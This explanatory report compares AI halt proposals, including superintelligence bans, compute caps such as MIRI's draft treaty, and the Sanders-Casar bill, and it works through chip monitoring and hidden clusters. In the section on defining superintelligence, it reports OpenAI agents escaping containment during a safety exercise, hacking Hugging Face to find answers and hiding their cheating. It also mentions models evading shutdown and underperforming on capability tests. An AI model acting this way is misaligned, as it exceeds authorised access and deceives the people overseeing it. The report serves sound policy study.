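# How the breadth of a proposed AI halt changes its political feasibility

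## What are the four kinds of AI halt, and what makes one broader than another?

An AI halt is a binding rule that stops some part of AI development. Its backers may call it a ban, a cap, a pause or a moratorium. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists four dangers that a halt could reduce: humans losing control of AI systems, malicious people misusing them, states going to war over them, and a small group using them to gain extreme power. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favors a worldwide halt.

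Proposed AI halts differ greatly in breadth, or how much AI activity they forbid. Some would apply only to AI systems that nobody has built yet, while others would stop much of the work now under way at the leading companies. To test the common assumption that a narrower halt is easier to pass, one has to know what each halt would cover, and that requires knowing how companies make AI models.

### Training, inference and compute

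Today's leading AI systems are general-purpose models, programs that can write prose and software, produce images or operate a computer. Engineers train models to do these things instead of coding each skill by hand. They feed the model huge amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. The last stage is deployment, when they use the model inside the company or offer it to customers.

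Inference, which means running a model after training, as happens whenever somebody asks a chatbot a question, takes far fewer chips than training does. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one takes a single cluster of a few chips. This is why most proposals concentrate on training. A government that wants to stop large training runs has to watch a modest number of enormous sites, but to stop people from running a finished model, it may have to watch every small cluster. Finished models are also easy to copy, because the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

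Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Developers do not always publish the figure, so larger runs may well exist. Compute appeals to regulators partly because the hardware is hard to hide and comes from few places. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from the factories of one company, TSMC, most of them in Taiwan.

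Compute is a rough measure of a model's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since early 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Final training runs also don't account for most of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than to the runs that produced finished models. A rule that limits the size of single training runs therefore leaves a good deal of activity unrestricted.

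A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. Signers of a 2023 open letter wanted a six-month pause on training any model more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, which many models have since surpassed.

### The four halts

A ban on superintelligence forbids building AI that is substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but leaves weaker systems legal. The signers of a 2025 statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for such a ban.

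A compute cap forbids any training run above a set number of operations but allows smaller runs and the use of existing models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls its version the "Compute Pause Button".

A capability-triggered pause forbids further development once models reach a measured level of ability, and leaves work below that level legal. One possible trigger is a model's ability to spread copies of itself without human help.

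A halt on all frontier development forbids any work that would push general-purpose AI past its present abilities, but allows existing models and narrow systems, such as those for medical research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a simple form, in which the US government would order AI companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Even this would not stop all progress, according to the paper, since companies could stockpile training data for later and their staff would go on finding cheaper ways to run models.

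Not all proposals fit into just one of these categories. In September 2026 the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and also pause "advanced AI" until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Other plans restrict the data centers or chips that AI companies need, rather than the AI they make. The US bill described in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) would prohibit the construction of new AI data centers, and Barnett and colleagues sketch a worldwide stop to AI chip production. Either measure would eventually slow every kind of AI work, but companies could still train any system on the hardware they already own.

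### What breadth consists of

An older classification distinguishes halts largely by when they begin and what would end them, not only by which systems they forbid. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, reports that the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant. It sorts their positions into a simple pause of some months, a "surgical" pause timed to fall just before dangerous AI arrives, a regulatory pause that lasts until an oversight agency is ready, and a total stop.

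A halt's breadth depends on the activities it covers as much as the systems it covers. It may cover training alone, or research and deployment too. Research matters because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a limit on training becomes less effective as those methods spread. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restriction on research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Such a restriction applies to people and ideas as well as machines, and he suggests regular interviews with researchers as one way to check compliance. Restricting deployment becomes urgent once a dangerous model exists, because a ban on training comes too late to stop it.

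A halt's breadth also depends on which countries it covers. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, puts the gain from an American halt at only about six months. Both figures for an American halt are informed guesses at best, but they imply that a national halt would be much narrower in effect than its wording suggests.

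Proposed halts differ most in length. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, distinguishes a short-term pause of months to years from a long-term moratorium, which might last decades. It also distinguishes a halt from an "off switch", its term for the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that would let governments halt AI on demand. A country could build an off switch without ever using it.

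Rules also differ in whether they apply at once or wait for a trigger. Waiting keeps the benefits of AI flowing for longer and makes early agreement less painful. Members of the AI Futures Project would start strong restrictions at about the point where companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point run from 2027 to 2030. But they warn that by the time everyone agreed it had arrived, AI might already have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government might have changed its mind. They are divided on whether to start strong restrictions today.

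### Why the four do not form a ladder

Strictly speaking, one halt is broader than another only if it forbids everything the other forbids and something more. Most pairs of halts can't be ranked this way, but a worldwide halt on frontier development is broader than a ban on superintelligence while both are in force, since nobody can reach superintelligence without first going past today's models.

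Compute caps are the simplest case because their breadth depends on a single number. Scher and colleagues would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, about 500 times less than Grok 4 used, which would prevent any company from training a new frontier model with present methods. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would be about 20 times what Grok 4 used. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, that cap would not stop any of them until almost two years after Grok 4.

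Even the low cap would not prohibit everything that a frontier halt would. Developers could keep improving models under the cap through better methods, or by letting models compute for longer when they are used, unless the rule also covered those activities. The cap would also block a very large training run for a narrow purpose, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, which a frontier halt might permit.

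The breadth of a capability trigger also depends on where the threshold is set. A threshold that current models already exceed amounts to an immediate halt at the frontier, while one set just short of superintelligence amounts to a superintelligence ban that relies on a capability test. Differences in duration make halts even harder to rank. A permanent ban on superintelligence is not obviously broader or narrower than a six-month freeze on all frontier work, because the freeze stops far more work but only for six months.

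### Feasibility and remaining risk

The feasibility of a halt depends on adoption, enforcement and durability. Adoption means putting the halt into force by law or treaty. Enforcement means detecting and stopping violations. Durability is whether those who could end the halt keep it going. Adoption and durability make up political feasibility, while enforcement is largely a technical matter of chips, inspectors and tests. The chances multiply, so a halt with a 50% chance of clearing each stage, given that it cleared the earlier ones, has a one-in-eight chance of clearing all three.

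Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, separates the objections to a halt. One is that governments are very unlikely to agree to serious restraint. Another is that restraint would not work, because signatories would cheat or some countries would stay out. He also doubts that a halt could easily last for decades, given how many actors could break it and how often political leadership changes. These problems also affect one another. Carlsmith points out that officials are less likely to set up a halt if they can foresee that it will fail. Barnett describes the reverse effect, in which a state that refuses inspection for political reasons makes hidden chips a worse technical problem for everybody else.

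Remaining risk is the danger that persists even if everyone obeys the halt. Even if every country honored a ban on superintelligence, companies could lawfully build models that help terrorists design a biological weapon. They could also build models that do AI research on their own, so the first country to break the ban could easily build superintelligence. A frontier halt removes more of this risk but leaves any harm that existing models can do.

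The four halts raise different questions under each heading.

| Halt | Adoption | Enforcement | Durability | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Will governments ban something that does not exist yet? | How can inspectors recognize a forbidden project before it succeeds? | Will the ban survive once a company or state seems close to success? | How dangerous are systems just below the line? |
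| Compute cap | Will companies accept a limit on their next model? | Can governments find and monitor enough of the chips? | Will governments lower the cap as methods improve? | What can developers build under the cap? |
| Capability-triggered pause | Can rivals agree on a level in advance? | Can tests catch a model that performs below its real ability? | Who decides when work may resume? | How much harm is possible before the trigger? |
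| Halt on all frontier development | Will states give up the expected economic and military gains? | Can inspectors tell forbidden research from permitted research? | How long will voters and investors bear the cost? | How dangerous are the models already in use? |

### Two hypotheses

The simple hypothesis is that narrower halts win more support but remove less risk, so choosing among them would mean trading safety for votes. The claim about support is plausible, because a narrow halt threatens fewer businesses and takes away fewer things that people already use. Carlsmith thinks plans are less likely to be adopted if they leave no room for harmless applications and no way to approve safe new systems.

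The opposing argument is that a narrow halt needs broad enforcement and so loses its advantage. To be confident that nobody is building superintelligence, inspectors have to know where the chips are and what they are computing, and enforcing a far wider ban would require much the same information. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. Barnett and colleagues compared five plans and found that all of them required substantial control over computing hardware. One of the five, *A Narrow Path*, aims only to prevent superintelligence for two decades, yet it includes a licensing system tied to training compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also aims to prevent superintelligence, and it does so by capping training runs far below the size of today's largest.

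All of that evidence comes from MIRI, whose researchers want a broad halt and picked the five plans because each involved halting something. Barnett also makes an exception for governments that will settle for much less certainty, which can rely on legal liability or companies' own reports and have less need for comprehensive monitoring of training runs.

The AI Futures Project, which is separate from MIRI, regards a complete pause as the easiest option to enforce within the United States, because auditors need only check that all computing power goes to customers. Under its more permissive options, auditors would have to verify how companies divide their computing power, recognize when an AI is helping with AI research, or estimate the risk of catastrophe month by month. This advantage may disappear between countries, because a pause without preparation might force each side to switch off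 most of its chips.

If the simple hypothesis is right, a narrow ban should stay more popular than a broad one after voters, companies and foreign governments learn what inspectors would have to do. If the rival hypothesis is right, the narrow ban should lose most of its lead once they do.

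## Can a ban on superintelligence alone be defined and enforced?

A ban on superintelligence forbids a result, while most safety rules forbid an action. Drivers can obey a speed limit because the car has a speedometer, but AI developers have no such instrument and learn what a model can do by testing it after training. A company that wants to obey the ban may therefore not know to stop until the forbidden system is already running.

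For most products this delay would be tolerable. If a car fails a crash test, the maker can fix or recall it. But people who want to ban superintelligence fear that nobody could recall it, because a system better than humans at nearly everything might outwit whoever tried to switch it off. If they are right, a regulator who waits for proof of superintelligence will act too late.

It may also be hard to prove in court that a model is superintelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, rejects the idea that AI ability lies on a single scale. It argues that very capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that those failures do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. An excellent result on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, does not show broad ability either. In a trial under the ban, the company could present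 its model's silly mistakes and the prosecutor could present its exam results, but neither would tell the jury whether the model was superintelligent.

Developers don't always know what their systems are doing, either. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. An inspector who relied on OpenAI's reports would not have learned of it any sooner.

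### The legal argument

Legal critics of outcome-defined bans argue that a criminal law must tell people in advance what they may not do. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for an ordinary person to follow. A ban on "systems that could cause human extinction" describes a feared harm, but an engineer cannot tell from a training plan whether it would break that law. The critics would rather ban something measurable, such as a training run above a certain size or a model that passes a certain test.

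Defenders answer that a campaign slogan can be vague as long as the statute is specific. "Assault weapon" is a vague phrase too, but when Congress banned assault weapons in 1994, it named particular models and listed features that would make other guns illegal. Lawmakers could define superintelligence the same way. But gun makers removed the listed features and went on selling similar rifles, and AI developers could likewise train a model to fail the official test for superintelligence without making it any less dangerous.

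Congress can also state a goal and leave the numbers to an agency. The Clean Air Act calls for standards that protect public health, and the Environmental Protection Agency decides how much soot that allows. An AI agency could similarly turn a ban on superintelligence into limits that engineers can measure, such as a compute cap or a capability threshold. This deals with the vagueness, but in practice companies would have to obey those limits, and the ban would only be the agency's reason for setting them.

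Another way to draft the ban is to target intent. A law could punish attempts to build superintelligence, much as prosecutors can charge somebody with attempted murder though nobody has died. Such a law would have some force because company leaders discuss the goal openly. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have both predicted superintelligence in the coming years. Under such a law, companies would find it hard to raise money or hire researchers for that stated purpose. But they could stop using the word and go on training larger general-purpose models, since the work looks much the same whether the goal is superintelligence or a better office assistant.

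### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have tried to write such a ban into law. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 and introduced it with a different definition on September 23.

The press release of September 3 described a ban on AI systems that "surpass human intelligence". A summary from the same day, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covered any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A system that only matches human performance across such a range would be superintelligent under the summary but not under the press release.

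The introduced bill sets a higher threshold than the summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. "Most" is stricter than "a broad range", since a model could outperform people in fifty fields and still do worse than them in hundreds. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, also describes a system that exceeds human ability.

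Both versions contain an alternative test, which a system would meet if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, even if it were not better than people at most things. The summary gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example, and the introduced bill also covers the destruction of humanity. No laboratory can safely test this capability directly, so evaluators would have to infer it from simulations and smaller tasks.

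An earlier Senate bill also defines superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, in September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists its criteria: the system can work for long stretches without human direction, think at least as well as people in most domains, and perhaps modify itself to escape human control. The performance bar is lower than in the introduced Sanders bill, because matching humans is enough, but the system must also have the other traits.

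| Text | Compared with humans | Range of tasks | Other tests | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, September 3, 2026 | Surpasses | Not specified | *Or* can overthrow governments, *or* has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands | Ban |
| Summary, September 3, 2026 | Matches or exceeds | A broad range | *Or* can disempower humanity | Ban |
| Bill introduced September 23, 2026 | Exceeds | Most | *Or* can destroy or disempower humanity | Ban |
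| S. 2938 (2025) | Matches or exceeds | Most | *And* works autonomously for long periods, *and* may modify itself to escape control | Federal evaluation |

S. 2938 can use a loose definition because a mistake would do less harm than under the Sanders bill. It would set up a federal evaluation program, which BillTrack50 describes as running for seven years unless Congress renews it. If officials wrongly suspected a model of approaching superintelligence, they would examine it more closely, whereas the same mistake under the Sanders bill could lead to a criminal trial.

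The introduced bill also forbids much more than superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's clause on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system with any one of the six traits it lists. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

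The September summary was less strict about some of these abilities. It assigned a new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as launching unauthorized cyberattacks. A developer could have fixed a model with such a capability under supervision, whereas the precursor clause makes having the model illegal.

The bill would also pause advanced AI, using a compute threshold that Stan gives as 10²⁵ operations, one-fiftieth of what Grok 4 used. If the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year, they passed that size nearly two and a half years before Grok 4. The pause would therefore immediately stop frontier work at all the leading companies. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. There is no deadline for this, so an administration that disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving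 posts empty.

Afterward, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. According to the September summary, it would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials would have to find every copy of the system's weights, and many supporters of a ban doubt that officials could still destroy a superintelligence once they had found it.

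Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face forced dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. The provision partly makes up for the lack of a way to measure how close a system is to superintelligence, because a developer who suspects that the next training run could produce it has a strong reason not to start. But it leaves developers to judge the risk themselves. Those who sincerely think the risk is small would feel free to go ahead, and they may be the people the law most needs to stop.

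### Do today's models already qualify?

On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the company's Astra model could qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), Axios reported. People usually treat AGI as a milestone well short of superintelligence. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes AGI as about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains, and superintelligence as far beyond that. This description of AGI nearly matches the September summary's definition of superintelligence. If Astra was AGI in this sense, it was already a forbidden system under the summary.

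Whether Astra would break the introduced bill depends on what Brockman meant by AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model that met that standard would come close to beating humans in most domains or tasks. Brockman's remark is weak evidence about Astra's abilities, since his company profits from such descriptions and AGI has no agreed test. Still, it would be awkward for OpenAI to tell investors it had built AGI while telling a court that its model was far below the legal limit.

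The phrase "human cognitive performance" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which humans. Leading models already outdo the average adult at many written tasks, from translation to programming. Scientific American uses a much higher standard, under which a superintelligence exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Depending on which standard a court used, it might find that companies had broken the law years ago or that nobody had. "Most domains" causes a similar problem, because there is no official list of domains, and medicine could count as one or a hundred.

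The precursor clause would probably cover current models even if the main definition did not. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are traits the bill lists. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built.

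That conclusion is plausible, but a company would have some defenses. A court might decide that a model "automates" AI research only if it does the whole job, from choosing the questions to running the experiments, and not if it merely helps human researchers. The press release is not part of the law, and judges may give it little weight. A company would have more trouble arguing that its model doesn't "greatly" accelerate research. Reason cites an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. The article calls it debatable whether a doubling is enough to meet the definition, but many juries would surely think so.

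The trait of deceiving humans is broader still. Many language models have given false answers that they had the information to correct, and a model that can write a convincing story about a liar has at least some capacity to deceive. Unless the department read the clause narrowly, the clause could forbid nearly every capable chatbot. The word "possess" would then extend the ban to ordinary users who had downloaded such a model.

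Reason's deeper complaint is that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Many laws do this. Governments forbid people to keep nerve gas, for example, because waiting until someone releases it would defeat the law's purpose. The complaint is more persuasive when the banned ability has many ordinary uses. Nerve gas has almost none, but a model that can speed up AI research can usually speed up other programming too.

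### Superintelligence and its precursors

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wants governments to ban it outright but regulate its precursors, the technologies and abilities that help someone build it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the group has been working with legislators in other countries on bans like one proposed in Britain.

ControlAI wants nobody to have superintelligence, so the ban on it needs no exceptions. Precursors such as large data centers and skilled coding models have uses that almost everyone wants to keep, so regulators could forbid the most dangerous ones and license others. They could then revise the list as technology changed, without reopening the question of whether anyone may build superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, whose lead author, Andrea Miotti, founded ControlAI, takes this approach. It would create a licensing system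 and forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems.

The distinction also answers part of the legal objection. The ban on superintelligence can stay vague because it mainly sets a goal, while the rules on precursors specify what engineers may do in their daily work. But this approach is no longer a ban on superintelligence alone. Most of the practical burden on companies would come from the rules on precursors, and a government that passed only the ban would have little to enforce.

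The Sanders bill largely treats superintelligence and its precursors alike. It permanently bans superintelligence, as ControlAI wants, but also bans any system with even one precursor trait. Under a licensing system, by contrast, a model that speeds up AI research might be legal if its developer accepted close supervision.

In November, Casar told an interviewer that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, should be a priority in the next Congress. Such a bill would target one precursor to superintelligence and leave general-purpose chatbots alone. It would still have to define recursive self-improvement. The Sanders bill uses the term only once, according to Reason, and does not define it. A workable law would have to distinguish between an engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in training software and a company that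 lets ten thousand agents design its next model without supervision, since both are using AI to improve AI.

### How a ban on the end product leads back to chips

If Congress banned superintelligence without a precursor clause or a pause, the agency enforcing the ban would have to judge projects in advance, because it could not wait for a finished superintelligence. It would probably begin by asking each company for its training plans, much as it would under the Sanders bill.

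Inspectors cannot tell from a developer's training plan exactly how capable the model will be, because the developer doesn't know either. They would need something they can measure instead. They could test the model at intervals during training, but its capabilities might jump past the banned level between two tests. They could also limit the size of the training run, which they can estimate in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run.

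That limit would only bind companies that reported their training runs truthfully. To find secret runs, the agency would have to know who owned large numbers of AI chips and how they were using them. It could require owners to register their chips, then compare the records with sales figures and send inspectors to data centers. Since a frontier training run takes at least ten thousand chips, the agency could ignore small owners at first.

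An agency enforcing the ban would eventually have to respond to more efficient training methods. If researchers found a way to reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, a project that had needed 100,000 chips would need only about 10,000 over the same period. The agency would then have to lower its compute limit and watch more sites, or else restrict research into better methods. Legal models could do much of that research, so the agency would also have to find out how companies were using the models they already had, which is much harder to detect from outside than a training run.

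The ban still could not be enforced against foreign developers. To address this, the September summary proposes export controls and seeking international agreements, and Roll Call reports that the new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. If other countries agreed to a ban, each would want evidence that the rest were obeying it, so each would need information about the others' chips and data centers.

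How many of these controls a government needs depends on how much compute superintelligence requires and how much uncertainty the government can accept. If only a few well-known companies could build it, a regulator might need only to review their training plans, station a few inspectors at each company and reward whistleblowers. Some employees would probably come forward, since several workers at leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill. If a small team could build superintelligence with rented chips, the regulator would need nearly all of the controls above. Nobody knows which case is true, but a government that expects a single violation to be catastrophic has reason to prepare for the harder one.

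### What risk would remain if everyone obeyed?

A ban on superintelligence alone would do little about misuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the challenges of very rapid AI progress, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the new dangers. A system could be very useful for any of these while doing worse than people at most other things. The ban would leave such a system legal unless it met the test about destroying or disempowering humanity.

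The same paper warns that the people who control superintelligence could use it to take over. A successful ban would remove that danger, but weaker systems could also help a small group seize power. Coups usually need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. An aspiring dictator with enough obedient AI systems might need far fewer of them. The Sanders bill might cover a system that could plan and carry out a coup by itself, but it is less clear that the bill would cover thousands of ordinary systems that each did a small part of the work for human plotters.

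Automated AI research would also stay legal, and it would make the ban harder to enforce. Hastings-Woodhouse reports the long-standing prediction that AI will eventually start improving itself repeatedly, and that this would lead past AGI to superintelligence. If legal models could do most of the research, a company would need fewer people to break the ban, and so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Regulators would also have less time to notice that a company had started.

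A developer might also cross the line by accident. Suppose a company stops scaling its models when it believes superintelligence is a year away. If the pace of research then doubles, the year becomes six months, and a test every three months covers twice as much progress as before. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so general ability may not be rising at that rate. But a company can obey the law in good faith and still misjudge how close it is to superintelligence, particularly if one training run brings a larger gain than it expected.

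Regulators could reduce the danger of overshooting by setting the limit well below superintelligence, but a larger safety margin would require them to forbid more legitimate work. The Sanders bill sets a very large margin. Its precursor clause would prohibit models that help design weapons or automate AI research, which would remove much of the risk that a ban on superintelligence alone leaves. By its sponsors' description, though, companies have already built some of the models it would prohibit.

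## What would a cap on training compute stop, and for how long?

Unlike a ban on superintelligence, a cap on training compute sets a number that developers can check before they start training, and inspectors can check it too. But the cap limits the compute used to train a model rather than the model's ability, so an unadjusted cap stops less each year as training methods improve.

### Why governments can control chips

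A warehouse full of chips is much harder to copy or smuggle abroad than a finished model. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks chips are easier to manage than uranium because manufacturers can build locks into them.

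*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies a government would need to watch. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes nearly all the AI processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. In a 2025 conference talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher guessed that about three factories produce all the core processors for AI chips. Inspectors at the factory gates could count what leaves.

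Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. An inspector who knows the owner may still not know where the chips are. Epoch AI has located the sites that house about 15% of them, though it looked only for the largest sites.

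### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would also have to show them the code and data, and use only training techniques from an approved list. An international technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, and stop the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval.

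The draft treats any unauthorized training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove what the finished model could do.

Existing models would stay in use. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many, so a ban on using those would not work. Scher and colleagues would instead limit further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could also permit runs above the cap for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

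To enforce this, countries would have to know where their chips are. The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared site. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect nearly all private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. Big data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

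Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matched. With present methods, training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, so a site with slow cables can run a model but can hardly train one. If inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues would prefer chips that report their own activity, but they expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop.

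### Two proposals with higher caps

Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap and about double what Grok 4 used. He would also limit a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. The speed limit would restrain a model after training as well, because a model running on more chips can do more work in a day. Companies would have to report any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or run at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second.

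Aguirre argues that such limits would not require intrusive surveillance, because a handful of large companies could enforce them through the chips they sell. A chip could prove its location, connect only to approved chips and stop working unless somebody renewed its license. But he concedes that a compute cap is crude, and that one this high would probably not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He would therefore make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once.

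The "Pause Button" report, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cites 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible first ceiling and focuses mostly on building the cap into hardware. In its most secure design, a small supervising processor sits in a sealed case with the AI chip, counts the operations and halts a run that reaches the limit. This device would take several years to develop. A cruder version gives each chip a budget of operations, after which the owner must apply for a new license. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips through a firmware update within about a year, but a capable government might forge the licenses.

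| Proposal | Bans training above | Monitors or licenses from | Ban level compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 1/500 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | 1/50 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 times |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 times |

### How long would a hidden cluster need?

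The limit of 16 chips makes sense once one works out how long a cheat would need to break the cap with them. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average half their top speed, 16 of them perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years, and a run of 10²² takes about two weeks. Scher and colleagues get two years for the larger run and 7.3 days for the smaller one because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. Under either assumption, someone with 16 hidden chips could reach the level that triggers monitoring within weeks but would need years to reach the forbidden level.

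Larger clusters need much less time. The table below applies the same assumptions to each size, and the last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's study of what outsiders can detect.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years | Almost nothing |
| 100 | 8 months | 630 years | A 12-meter container |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years | Cooling units like a hospital's |
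| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.3 years | Cooling towers and a 10-megawatt load |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months | A site that is very hard to hide |

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s because it needs large cooling towers, which are normally found on much bigger buildings. A site with 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as hotels and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000 figure on one openly published image classifier, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They note that intelligence agencies may do better, but warn that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 chips or even more.

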